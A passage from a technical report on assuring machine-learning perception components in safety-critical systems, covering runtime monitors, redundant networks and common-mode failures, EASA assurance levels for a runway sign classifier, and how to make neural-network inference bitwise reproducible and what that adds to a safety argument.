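If all this holds, the safety claim can depend entirely on the conventional channel, and a bad network would only make the tug stop too often. The network still carries part of the safety burden if the laser channel is not good enough by itself. At ten obstacles an hour, the SIL 2 limit allows the laser channel to miss one in 10 million. If the network stops for 99 obstacles in 100, the laser channel may miss one in 100,000 of those that remain. But the safety argument then depends on the network's 99% and on the assumption that the laser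 is no more likely to miss the objects the network misses than any others.

### When there is nothing to check against

The tug's monitor works because distance is easy to measure and stopping distance is easy to calculate. Many perception tasks have no such check. A monitor for the gauge-reading network could reject a pressure that jumps by an impossible amount, but it could not detect a plausible wrong reading without another way to measure the pressure, and a plant with a second pressure sensor would hardly need the network. Software that could confirm that an image contains no pedestrian would be a pedestrian detector.

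False alarms are another drawback. A monitor that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so if it raises a false alarm on one image in 10,000, it will stop the tug 3.6 times an hour. Staff who see that many needless stops may switch the monitor off. Waiting for three alarms in a row would prevent many of these stops, but it would delay a necessary stop by 0.2 seconds, in which the tug travels 60 centimetres at full speed.

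The fallback can also be dangerous. Unlike the tug, which can stop almost anywhere, an aircraft in flight cannot stop, and one that stops on a runway may be in the path of a landing aircraft. Designers therefore have to find a safe action for every state and ensure that the monitor can detect which state the system is in. They also have to decide when the network may take control again. The example monitor architecture in a report from ONR, the UK's nuclear regulator, includes recovery paths after faults and failures.

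### Two networks instead of one

If no conventional check exists, designers can run two different networks on the same task, but they then have to choose how to combine the outputs. If the tug brakes when either network detects an obstacle, it misses an obstacle only when both networks miss it, but it also stops for every false alarm from either one. If it brakes only when both agree, it makes fewer needless stops but misses more obstacles.

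Suppose that each network misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the tug brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same obstacle once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each network's misses have a cause that affects both, such as a dirty lens. With p for the probability of a miss and β for the shared fraction,

P(both miss) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081

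or about once in 10,000. The shared causes make a joint miss about 100 times more likely, and they account for more than 99% of the total. Improving either network's other errors would make almost no difference.

Networks can fail together even without an identifiable shared cause, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of obstacles are hard to see, each network misses a tenth of these, and neither misses any others. Each still misses one obstacle in 1,000. Even if the two networks' misses are independent for any given obstacle, both miss 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all obstacles, which is again one in 10,000. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for conventional programs in 1985. If θ(x) is the probability that a newly developed version fails on input x, then two versions developed independently fail together with probability

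E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

where E is the average over all inputs and Var is the variance. The result equals the simple product only if every input is equally difficult.

The best-known experiment on this question used handwritten programs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programs written independently to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. More than one program failed on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce, and eight programs failed on two of them.

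Image networks appear to behave similarly. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared the errors that image networks and people made on the same pictures. The networks' errors were remarkably consistent with one another regardless of architecture, while networks and people agreed little more than chance would predict. The networks had learned from the same large collection of photographs and the test pictures were deliberately unusual, so the result does not give a value of β for an aircraft camera. It does suggest that changing the architecture does little to make errors differ. A second channel using a different physical principle, such as radar, is more promising, although fog or a shared power supply could still affect both channels.

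Using two networks therefore moves much of the burden to the claim that they fail independently, which is expensive to test. By the zero-failure rule, about 3,000 demands are enough to show that one network fails less than once in 1,000. Showing directly that two networks fail together less than once in a million takes about 3 million. A team that tests each network on 3,000 demands and multiplies the results has assumed the other factor of 1,000. (Two copies of the same network can reveal a hardware fault in one of them, but they will make the same mistakes.)

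### Rejecting inputs outside the ODD

A detector placed in front of the network can reject inputs from conditions the network was not built for. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires that inputs in service fit the distribution identified during development.

Let q be the share of demands outside the ODD, m the share of those that the detector lets through, and e the network's error rate on accepted inputs inside the ODD. If the network is always wrong outside the ODD, and the system responds safely to every rejected input,

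P(failure) ≤ (1 − q)e + qm

The gauge reader's misreadings can be allowed to cause failure on at most about 1.3 × 10⁻³ of demands. If the glass is fogged on 1% of demands and the detector misses one fogged image in 20, fog contributes 5 × 10⁻⁴. An error rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ on clear glass brings the total to about 10⁻³, which is within the limit. Without the detector, fog alone would contribute 10⁻².

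The plant still has to do something when the detector rejects an image. If it shuts down each time and the glass is fogged for 1% of the year, it loses about 88 hours of production. It could ask an operator to read the gauge instead, but then the safety case has to include the operator.

The kind of detector determines how much of the claim moves to a conventional part. Ordinary code can check conditions that sensors measure directly, such as brightness, humidity or the aircraft's speed, and engineers can verify that code in the usual way. Other detectors are themselves ML components that learn what familiar images look like and reject those that differ. Their developers have to show how often the detector misses unfamiliar images without knowing what those images might contain.

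Neither kind catches errors inside the ODD. A black pallet under normal factory lighting may satisfy every condition the tug's makers listed, so a detector based on that list would accept the image even though the network misses the pallet. The detector also depends on how well the developers defined the ODD.

### The runway sign classifier

The runway sign reader is the most complete published attempt to raise a network's assurance level through architecture. The original Level D version only informed the pilot. The Level C version can also trigger a cockpit alert or automatic braking, for example if the aircraft is about to cross a holding position without permission.

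*Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes combining architectural safeguards with extra checks on the data and the models. In the version built for *Runway Sign Classifier*, two different networks process the camera images in parallel, and a conventional monitor compares their outputs. The team argues that each network can then be Level D while the whole system meets Level C. ARP4754A, aviation's guideline for system development, allows similar reductions in level for conventional designs when the failure condition occurs only if two independent parts both fail.

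The team wrote eight requirements for the architecture, most of them meant to keep the networks different:

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Type | YOLOv2, which finds and classifies signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them |
| Main image-processing network | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Source of images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

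Different people developed the two networks, and the team kept the datasets in separate repositories. The requirements also specify different electronic hardware, but the team tested the models without running them on the target hardware.

Each network outputs the type of sign and a box around it. The monitor passes on the first network's output if both networks report the same type and their boxes overlap enough. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. It measures overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, so identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0.

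The team set the minimum overlap at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. The calculation does not limit how often the system may give a wrong answer. The test is loose, since two boxes of equal size can be offset by half their width and still pass. On the test images the average overlap was 0.66. The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.54, which is impossible for a score between 0 and 1. The curve parameters in another version of the paper imply about 0.15, and on that curve about 2% of scores fall below the threshold.

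The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its test set, but networks that make almost no errors in a test provide almost no evidence about whether their errors coincide. The team did not report how often both networks were wrong at once. It regarded the spread of overlap scores as consistent with the networks' dissimilarity. Those scores show that the networks draw boxes differently, but not that they fail on different signs.

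The networks also share a camera, so glare or dirt can affect both. Their datasets come from different simulators but follow the same data requirements, which list three airports, four kinds of weather, four times of day (dawn, morning, afternoon and dusk) and narrow ranges of distance and camera position. If neither dataset includes night scenes, both networks have the same gap. If both miss a sign, there is no disagreement for the monitor to detect.

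The datasets serve as requirements, as they do at Level D. The team tagged each image with the data requirements it met and built a tool, DataTrace, that links images to requirements and charts how many images cover each requirement. This restores traceability between the written data requirements and the images, but not between the images and the model's weights.

Besides the 14 Level C objectives that the team met directly, it covered four by testing the models instead of the final code. It assigned another five to the architecture, although its detailed analysis relies on the architecture for only four:

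- identifying derived low-level requirements
- tracing low-level requirements to high-level ones
- covering the low-level requirements with tests
- covering every statement in the code with tests

The fifth concerns how parts of the software exchange data and control. Conventional analysis could meet it, but the team left that work out of the study.

The case study shows in detail what a Level C submission could contain. Its weakest step is using two networks to excuse the four missing objectives, because this depends on the networks being independent, which nobody measured. Marking the output as invalid is also safe only because a pilot is watching, since an aircraft without a pilot would still need to know where to stop. The team has left the version for fully autonomous taxiing to future work.

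### EASA's refusal to lower the level

EASA's 2024 concept paper rules out lowering the assurance level from Level C to Level D. It states that "no assurance level reduction should be performed for items within AI/ML constituents", although EASA intends to revisit the limit as experience grows. Bezzecchi and colleagues interpret this to mean that an ML component gets no credit simply for being part of a larger system. The FAA was equally strict with the Collins cruise-level adviser.

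EASA would presumably expect Level C evidence for both networks in the sign classifier. This may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the 2023 EASA guidance the team used has no counterpart to the four objectives that the team could meet only through architecture. A European applicant would therefore not need two networks to justify leaving those objectives unmet, but would have to provide learning assurance at Level C for each network, including a bound on its error on new data.

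Supporters of architectural credit can point out that aviation already gives it to conventional systems. A simple monitor that engineers can verify completely may also improve safety more than much more documentation about training would. If adding a monitor earns no credit, developers have less reason to pay for one. EASA recognises the value of such safeguards, and its framework includes "safety risk mitigation" for cases where developers cannot fully open the "black box". However, it treats this mitigation as a response to the remaining risk, and the ban on level reduction still applies.

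The best argument for EASA's position is that a reduction from Level C to Level D exempts a network from most of the objectives it could never have met, which is far more relief than conventional software gets. A conventional program at Level D still has a design that people can read, even if the standard no longer requires them to check it. The usual reduction also assumes that engineers can judge whether two parts are independent, and the evidence on shared errors gives little reason to trust that judgement for two image networks.

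A sensible rule would treat the two designs differently. If a conventional channel can keep the system safe alone, as the tug's laser brake might, the network should get a lower level because its errors no longer determine whether anyone gets hurt. Two networks that check each other should get credit only for the joint failure rate that their developers can demonstrate. EASA's wording may allow the lower level in the first case, since it refers to items within an ML component and a laser brake would be outside that component. Designers could argue that the whole component needs only a lower level from the start. The stricter reading by Bezzecchi and colleagues makes that uncertain, so an applicant should settle this with EASA before choosing an architecture.

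EASA's later proposals have not clearly settled whether a safeguard can lower the assurance level of a network in the same system. In its summary of NPA 2025-07, the proposed rules of November 2025, EASA says that it expects to maintain the current level of safety, but does not mention lowering assurance levels. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that a system's safety impact will help determine its assurance requirements, "as with classical systems". That describes how the system gets its level, but not how a network inside it does.

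Under the proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, from June 2026, an AI system that makes operations safer overall could have its required assurance level lowered by one, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the proposal. An EASA board would judge each case, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set minimum level. This "net safety benefit" is credit for the accidents a system prevents, whereas architectural credit is for limiting the harm from its errors. A sign reader with a single network might therefore qualify if it prevented many runway incursions, but a network that only saved fuel would not, however well guarded it was.

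Issue 3 also proposes that in systems with full authority, an independent monitor, or "operational oversight system", could replace the person who would otherwise supervise the AI. Its designers would face the same problem as the tug's, since it could catch a perception error only if it had another way to find out what was really there. EASA's announcement of Issue 3 does not mention level reduction, so developers of a Level C function should plan on Level C evidence for every network in it until the agency publishes a final text.

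## How can inference be made identical bit for bit on fixed, self-hosted infrastructure?

A frozen network repeats its outputs exactly if the same kind of processor does the same arithmetic in the same order every time. On self-hosted hardware, this means fixing the weights, the software, the processors and the number of inputs the processors handle together. Most of the research concerns large language models, whose users can get different answers to the same question from a shared server, but rounding works the same way in a network that reads a pressure gauge.

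### How rounding can change an answer

Computers usually store fractions and very large numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Ordinary double precision keeps about 16 decimal digits, and the order of addition can then change the result:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

The exact value of the second bracket is −99,999,999,999,999,999,999. Double-precision numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so the computer rounds the bracket to −10²⁰ and the 1 disappears. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that, unlike in ordinary addition, the grouping of the terms can change the result.

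Neural networks often use shorter formats, which round more coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, their sum is more than half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time, each result rounds back down to 1.

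These differences are usually harmless. The factory tug brakes at a score of 0.5, so a change in the last digits matters only when the score is almost exactly 0.5. Small differences have many more chances to matter in a language model, which writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and adds each token to the input for the next. Even with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, a tiny change can swap the top two. In one case that Yuan and colleagues recorded, one run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers continued from different text.

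Near-ties between the two most probable tokens are common enough to affect long answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.6 million tokens and found that in about 1% of cases, the top token was at most a tenth more probable than the second. If rounding changes one token in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 63% chance of containing at least one such change.

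### Separating the causes

Some variation is deliberate, such as a chatbot's random choice of words. An operator can remove this randomness with greedy decoding, or make it repeatable by fixing the random number generator's seed.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) points out that language models normally run without atomic additions, which can make two runs differ even when nothing else has changed. In an atomic addition, the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) add their results to one running total as they finish, so the order depends on which core finishes first. Engineers often blame the remaining variation on parallel processing, but multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives identical results. For *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tested many models and traced true randomness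 only to certain routines that unpack weights stored as small integers. With a different routine, the same model's outputs repeated exactly.

Batch size is the main cause of differing outputs on a shared server. Servers save time by processing several requests together, and the software splits up the sums differently for different batch sizes. In Cankaya's tests, the output depended on the number of other requests in the batch but never on their content. If 40 gauge cameras share one server, the same image might be in a batch of 3 one day and 12 the next, and the network's output could differ in the last digits. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) describes the same problem in models that generate images.

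Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to a large open-weight model with greedy decoding. It received 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so the first difference was not an error.

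Yuan and colleagues measured how accuracy varied when they ran a small reasoning model in 12 configurations, combining two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 9 percentage points, which is only about three problems. On a set of 500 problems, it was about 1 point.

An average score can also hide the changes. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, found that changing only the load on a server altered a model's answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems but moved its overall accuracy by 0.3 points, a shift that an operator monitoring only accuracy would probably not notice.

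The number of GPUs matters because each GPU adds up its own share of a sum before the server combines the shares. The type matters because Nvidia's GPU generations round differently inside their matrix units, in ways the company does not document. Cooper and colleagues compared three types of Nvidia GPU and found that 31% to 100% of answers, depending on the model and test, differed between at least two of them. Switching to another maker's chip can cause larger differences. *Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) cites tests in which models' outputs on an AMD chip differed from those on an Nvidia GPU in 0.2% of cases, and outputs on an Apple chip differed in 14.1%. Replacing a GPU with another of the same model should be safe, since Cankaya found that such GPUs gave identical outputs.

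Software updates can change results too. When Cankaya moved from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, a model's internal values changed by 1–5%. Moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the GPU tested. Switching inference engines, the programs that load and run a model, can change results even more. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), the same model scored 78.6% on a mathematics test in one engine and 74.1% in another.

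Some differences that appear to come from hardware are caused by changes in the input. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template inserts the date, so when Cooper and colleagues' tests ran past midnight, the model received a different prompt. This alone caused up to 37.6% of the answers to differ between GPUs.

Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that the provider of a hosted service may also change the model itself. A customer who gets a different answer to the same question may be unable to tell whether the provider updated the model without notice or the server was busier.

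### Making results independent of the batch

A GPU carries out each operation with a small program called a kernel. A kernel is batch-invariant if it adds up one request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels for the three operations in a language model that involve long sums.

**Normalisation** rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, which requires adding up their squares. When the batch is large, each core can process one list from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave some cores idle, so a standard kernel may split each list among several cores. The batch-invariant kernel never splits a list, even if this leaves some cores idle.

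**Matrix multiplication** makes up most of a network's computation. A kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles and assigns them to cores. When the batch is small, standard software may split the sums within a tile or use a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. The batch-invariant kernel uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch. Thinking Machines Lab's version ran about 20% slower than Nvidia's library. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a 63% loss in peak speed with the same kernels, so the slowdown depends heavily on the hardware and the shape of the matrices.

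**Attention** combines information from earlier tokens, which can mean adding thousands of terms for each new token. A standard kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 when many cores are free, and two groups of 500 when they are not. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the group size instead of the number of groups, so it always divides those tokens into three groups of 256 and one of 232. It must also treat stored and new tokens as one sequence. With blocks of 32 tokens, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones fill five blocks if handled separately but four if handled together.

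With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after improvements to attention.

The two most common open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, have since added modes based on this approach, but turning one on does not guarantee identical outputs. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested four such configurations while varying the batch size, the division of long prompts into chunks, the reuse of stored results, and whether the engine processed tokens together or one at a time. Three of the four configurations matched on every comparison with a Llama model, but all four showed mismatches in every category with a Gemma model. An operator therefore needs to test the exact model and configuration in use.

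Qin and colleagues also built their own inference engine and used automated provers to show that scheduling, stored results and batch size cannot change its outputs. The outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof assumes that some components are correct, including the compiler that produces the GPU instructions.

### Fixed batches and selective checking

If every batch has the same shape, the kernels do not need to be batch-invariant. Most standard kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. *CoRun* (2026) fills empty places with padding to keep the shape constant, and *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape for each installation. The gauge server could always process 16 images, adding blank ones when fewer arrive. A camera with its own computer avoids the problem because its batch size is always one.

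Gond and colleagues keep the fast kernels and check their results afterwards. The server generates a few dozen tokens as usual, then recomputes them in a batch of fixed shape. It releases the tokens that match, and if one differs, it rolls back to the last match and continues from there. More than half of the requests needed no rollback.

This method does extra work only for the requests that need repeatable answers. With SGLang's deterministic mode, by contrast, Gond and colleagues found that one such request in a batch of 11 cut the whole server's output from 931 tokens a second to 415.

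Newer methods give less reason to check only some requests. Xin and colleagues report that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant once their settings are fixed, and that results vary because the engine changes those settings to suit the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few settings that matter and tunes them for the expected traffic. For comparison, they adapted the roll-back method to a newer version of SGLang. The roll-back method's typical response time was 15–20% longer than Detent's even when only 2% of requests needed repeatable answers, although Detent makes every answer repeatable. The roll-back method was slightly faster on one set of long documents when no more than 20% of requests needed repeatable answers.

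### Different numbers and types of processor

Batch-invariant kernels do not solve the problem of splitting a network across GPUs. Suppose a node must add eight numbers, a to h. Two GPUs might compute

(((a + b) + c) + d) + (((e + f) + g) + h)

while four GPUs would start with a + b, c + d, e + f and g + h. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference Across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, arrange every sum as a tree:

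((a + b) + (c + d)) + ((e + f) + (g + h))

The grouping is the same whether one GPU computes the whole tree, two each compute half, or four each compute a pair.

They tested an 8-billion-parameter model in 12 configurations, combining one, two, four or eight GPUs with three batch sizes. With standard software, the 12 configurations gave 12 different answers to each problem in a set of competition mathematics. Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the average to about eight different answers per problem, and adding the tree reduced it to one. Response times rose by 56–135%, partly because the new kernels were not yet well optimised.

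Identical results are harder to get across different types of GPU. One approach is to use higher-precision arithmetic, so that rounding rarely changes the top token. With 32-bit numbers, Yuan and colleagues found that only 2.2% of one model's answers to a set of 500 problems differed between configurations, compared with more than 90% in bfloat16. But full 32-bit inference roughly doubles memory use and running time, and it still cannot guarantee agreement. Cooper and colleagues found that reducing rounding error tenfold also reduces the number of flipped tokens about tenfold, but that no level of precision eliminates them.

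They therefore avoided the GPUs' matrix units and used ordinary arithmetic instructions, whose rounding follows a published standard. This made the outputs of the network's linear layers (which multiply their inputs by weight matrices) identical on all three types of GPU. Across 12 combinations of model and test, only one problem still produced different text, and they traced the difference to an attention kernel they had not replaced.

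In June 2026, Cankaya showed that an emulator running on a conventional processor can predict a GPU's outputs exactly. The emulator reproduces each rounding step, the order of addition inside the matrix units, and the GPU's approximations of functions such as exponentials. It matched every value in one type of network block on four GPU models. In the more complicated attention block, it matched all 71 million values in a test with 4,000 tokens. It does not yet cover some common network designs or certain Nvidia kernels that handle short inputs. Still, the result is strong evidence that differences in output come from identifiable causes rather than chance.

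### What it costs now

The table compares several methods with the standard settings of the same engine. The figures for SGLang, vLLM and Detent come from Xin and colleagues' tests on four-GPU servers.

| Method | Time compared with standard settings | What can vary without changing the output |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab's kernels (2025) | 1.6–2.1 times | Batch size |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.6–6.3 times | Batch size |
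| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.8–10.3 times | Batch size |
| Detent | 1.01–1.22 times | Batch size |
| Zhang and colleagues' tree | 1.6–2.4 times | Batch size and number of GPUs |

Small installations slow down less. Xin and colleagues measured a 39–49% increase in typical response time for SGLang's deterministic mode with a smaller model on one GPU. This is similar to the 34% average slowdown reported in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). Detent's low overhead depends on predictable traffic, and one workload ran about four times slower with settings tuned for another.

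vLLM previously required an Nvidia H100 or newer, but its documentation page *Batch Invariance* now lists Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, AMD's Instinct range and Intel GPUs. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists two options for attention software that work with stored prompts, divided prompts and random sampling, and a third that does not support stored prompts.

### What to pin and log

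Cankaya says that reproducing an output requires knowing the GPU model, the exact weights, how the network is divided among GPUs, the software versions and the batch size at each step. The table adds the items that affect the input and the choice of tokens.

| Item | What a self-hosting operator should fix and record | Can a hosted customer control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A cryptographic hash of the exact file, and its number format | No |
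| Input | The exact data that enter the network, with the preprocessing code, prompt template and any inserted date | Only what the customer sends |
| Random choices | Greedy decoding, or the sampling settings and seed for each request | Only if the service offers these settings |
| Processors | Exact model, driver and firmware | No |
| Layout | Number of processors, and how the network is divided among them | No |
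| Software | Versions of the engine, libraries and compiler, with all settings and custom kernels | No |
| Batch | A fixed size or a tested batch-invariant mode; otherwise, the size and shape at every step | No |
| Stored results | Whether the engine reuses earlier work, and how it divides long inputs | No |
| Output | The answer and a hash of the raw scores | Only what the service returns |

Some software tunes itself automatically at startup by timing several versions of a kernel and keeping the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues repeated such a search on the same GPU, they got a different version for one of nine matrix shapes. The operator should turn tuning off or save the selected versions along with the other settings.

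The operator can check the setup by replaying a stored set of inputs and comparing hashes of the outputs. The operator should run the inputs alone, in batches of several sizes, and after a restart. Any change to an item in the table is a reason to repeat the test. These records also let an investigator replay an incident.

A customer of a hosted service can save prompts and answers, but cannot confirm which weights, GPU or batch size produced the answers. A contract could require the provider to keep a version unchanged, but an auditor would still need the weights and the provider's records to check this with Cankaya's method. A team that needs bitwise reproducibility should therefore run the model itself, or negotiate a dedicated installation with access to these records.

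### Small embedded models

A network built into a tug or an aircraft is easier to control because it usually runs on a known processor and can handle one image at a time. Engineers can also replace the inference engine with generated code. A code generator reads the trained model on a development computer and writes C code similar to the taxi-brake routine, with the weights in constant tables and loops of fixed length. The finished program does not choose kernels or request memory while it runs, and its source code shows the order of every addition.

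However, a compiler may change that order if its speed settings let it regroup sums. It may also merge a multiplication and an addition into one instruction, which rounds once instead of twice. Cankaya had to reproduce one such merged operation to match the GPU. Mathematical libraries can also return slightly different values for functions such as cosine. Engineers should therefore turn off the settings that relax floating-point rules and fix the versions of the compiler and libraries.

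Integer arithmetic avoids most of these problems because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. Engineers represent each weight and input as a small integer multiplied by a scale factor. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in size, so a 32-bit total can hold 131,071 such products without overflowing. The runway-sign network's images contain 49,152 numbers, so even a node connected to all of them would stay within that limit, and the order of addition would not matter. The program must still scale the total down for the next layer, and every version must round the same way when it does.

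Converting a network to integers can change its decisions, however. The small taxi-brake network computes

score = 1 − max(0, distance − 49) − max(0, speed − 14)

and brakes if the score is above zero. At 49.65 metres and 14.15 metres per second, the score is 0.2 and the brake comes on. Suppose the integer version measures both inputs in steps of 0.25. It rounds them to 49.75 and 14.25, the score becomes exactly 0 and the brake stays off. The integer version will repeat this answer perfectly, but it is not the trained network's answer.

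The deployed code here lacks semantics preservation, which means keeping the meaning of the trained model. Engineers can still prove a limited form of this property for this network. Rounding changes each input by at most 0.125, and each input change alters the score by no more than that amount, so the original and deployed scores never differ by more than 0.25. The brake commands therefore agree whenever the original score is more than 0.25 from zero. The engineers can then ask whether the remaining cases matter for safety.

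This kind of proof becomes less useful for deep networks because the error bound can grow far larger than the true difference. If each layer can double the error it receives and adds a rounding error of its own, the bound after 20 layers is about a million times the error from one layer.

It is better to convert a deep network to integers before the final tests and treat the integer version as the trained model. The deployed code then has to reproduce that model exactly. Engineers can prove that the code for each type of layer computes the right formula and that the generator connects the layers in the right order. They can also compare every intermediate value between the development computer and the target processor, and count any differing bit as a failure.

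The argument also has to cover the compiler, since the processor runs object code, not C. CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, can provide this part of the argument for the processors it supports. With other compilers, engineers have to rely on tests of the object code.

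## What does bitwise reproducibility add to a safety argument?

Bitwise reproducibility makes other evidence about a network easier to check and reuse, but it is not evidence that the network's answers are right. It helps most when engineers change something that should not affect the outputs, such as a driver or a processor board.

### The argument for it

All four premises of the case for reproducibility can hold for the factory tug if its makers keep the hardware and software fixed.

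**Engineers can repeat tests exactly.** Suppose the tug's network misses 12 obstacles in 20,000 stored images. An assessor who runs the same images should find the same 12 misses. If the assessor finds 13, something in the setup has changed and the team must find out what. Without reproducibility, the extra miss might be a harmless effect of rounding. The second run adds no statistical evidence, because it uses the same 20,000 images.

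**Engineers can show that the tested network is the one in service.** Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), inspectors check that the software came from a controlled library, that staff loaded it by the approved procedure, and that the part numbers and data-integrity checks in the installed unit are correct. These inspections could miss a processor that does different arithmetic with the same files. The tug's makers can check for this by running stored images on the finished tug and comparing a hash of the outputs with the test laboratory's hash. Cankaya describes rounding errors as a fingerprint of the hardware and software, which an auditor could use to check an operator's claims. A match doesn't prove the two setups are identical, because some firmware differences left the outputs unchanged in Cankaya's tests.

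**Investigators can replay incidents.** If the tug hits a pallet and a recorder has kept the image, engineers can run the network on it again. If the network outputs "clear", it missed the pallet, and if it outputs "obstacle", they should examine the computer, the timing and the brake. If the network's outputs varied from run to run, the replay could leave both explanations open. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that EASA's guidance already covers data recording for accident investigation. The recorder has to store the exact pixels, since ordinary image compression alters them. Storing ten 128 × 128 colour images a second takes about 1.8 gigabytes an hour.

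**Duplicate computers can check each other exactly.** If two computers run the same network on the same image and the computation is bitwise reproducible, any difference between their outputs reveals a fault. If harmless rounding differences affected one image in 1,000, an exact comparison at 10 images a second would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Ignoring differences below 0.01 would stop these alarms, but it would also hide a hardware fault that moved a score from 0.503 to 0.497 and released the brake. Both computers need the same digital image, so they have to share a camera, and a dirty lens would affect both equally.

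A single computer can also test itself with stored images, which can improve the hardware calculation under IEC 61508. Suppose the gauge reader's computer develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour. With yearly tests, its average probability of failure on demand is about 4.4 × 10⁻³. If a daily run of stored images reveals 90% of these faults, and technicians repair them at once, the probability becomes

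(0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2) + (0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 24 / 2) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁴

This is a tenfold improvement, though a comparison that allowed a small tolerance would probably find most of the same faults. The self-test does not address the network's misreadings.

### Two reproducible networks

Suppose the tug's makers have trained two networks. Network A misses one obstacle in 100, and network B misses one in 10 million, the highest rate the tug's SIL 2 limit allows. Both are bitwise reproducible, so their hashes match, their incidents replay exactly and their duplicate computers agree.

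An assessor who receives one of the networks without a label can't use any of this to tell which it is. By Bayes' rule,

odds of B after a check = odds of B before it × P(B passes) / P(A passes)

Both networks are certain to pass a reproducibility check, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. In a test with 300 realistic, independent obstacles, network B will almost certainly detect them all, but network A has only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, chance of doing so. If the network passes, even odds become about 20 to 1 in favour of B. Reproducibility then helps the assessor confirm that the tested network is the one on the tug.

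A real experiment shows the same separation between copying a network faithfully and having a network that performs well. In *From Compression to Deployment*, Kızılateş (2026) trained a tiny network from five random starting points to recognise activities such as walking and sitting, then converted each version to a compact number format. All five converted versions gave the same answer as their originals on at least 99.91% of 3,399 test samples, but their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed and false detections, ranged from 0.663 to 0.913. The worst version differed from its original on only three samples, so the network was already poor before conversion.

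Reproducibility also does not close the main gaps in the assurance of network B. A hash identifies the network's weights but does not link any of them to a requirement. Replaying an image does not show how the network will respond to a new kind of pallet. The network may still command braking for one frame and not for a nearly identical one.

### The same error across a fleet

If 500 tugs run the same reproducible network, an image that causes an error in one will cause the same error in all of them, which fits the definition of a systematic failure.

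Suppose a supplier introduces a new kind of wrapping, and there is a 1% chance that the network cannot recognise it. With a shared network, there is a 99% chance that no tug hits a wrapped pallet and a 1% chance that all 500 do. If each tug had its own network with an independent 1% chance of the same weakness, about five tugs would hit a wrapped pallet. The average number of collisions is five in both cases, but the shared network concentrates them in a single week.

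This happens mainly because the tugs share the same weights. If the network gives the pallet a score of 0.1, tiny rounding differences will not raise it to 0.5 on any tug. Letting the rounding vary across the fleet would therefore give almost no protection and would make the error harder to investigate. With reproducible outputs, engineers can confirm the failure once, test a correction on the recorded image and know that the result applies to every tug. They still have to check that the correction works for other images of the wrapping.

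### When a small tolerance is enough

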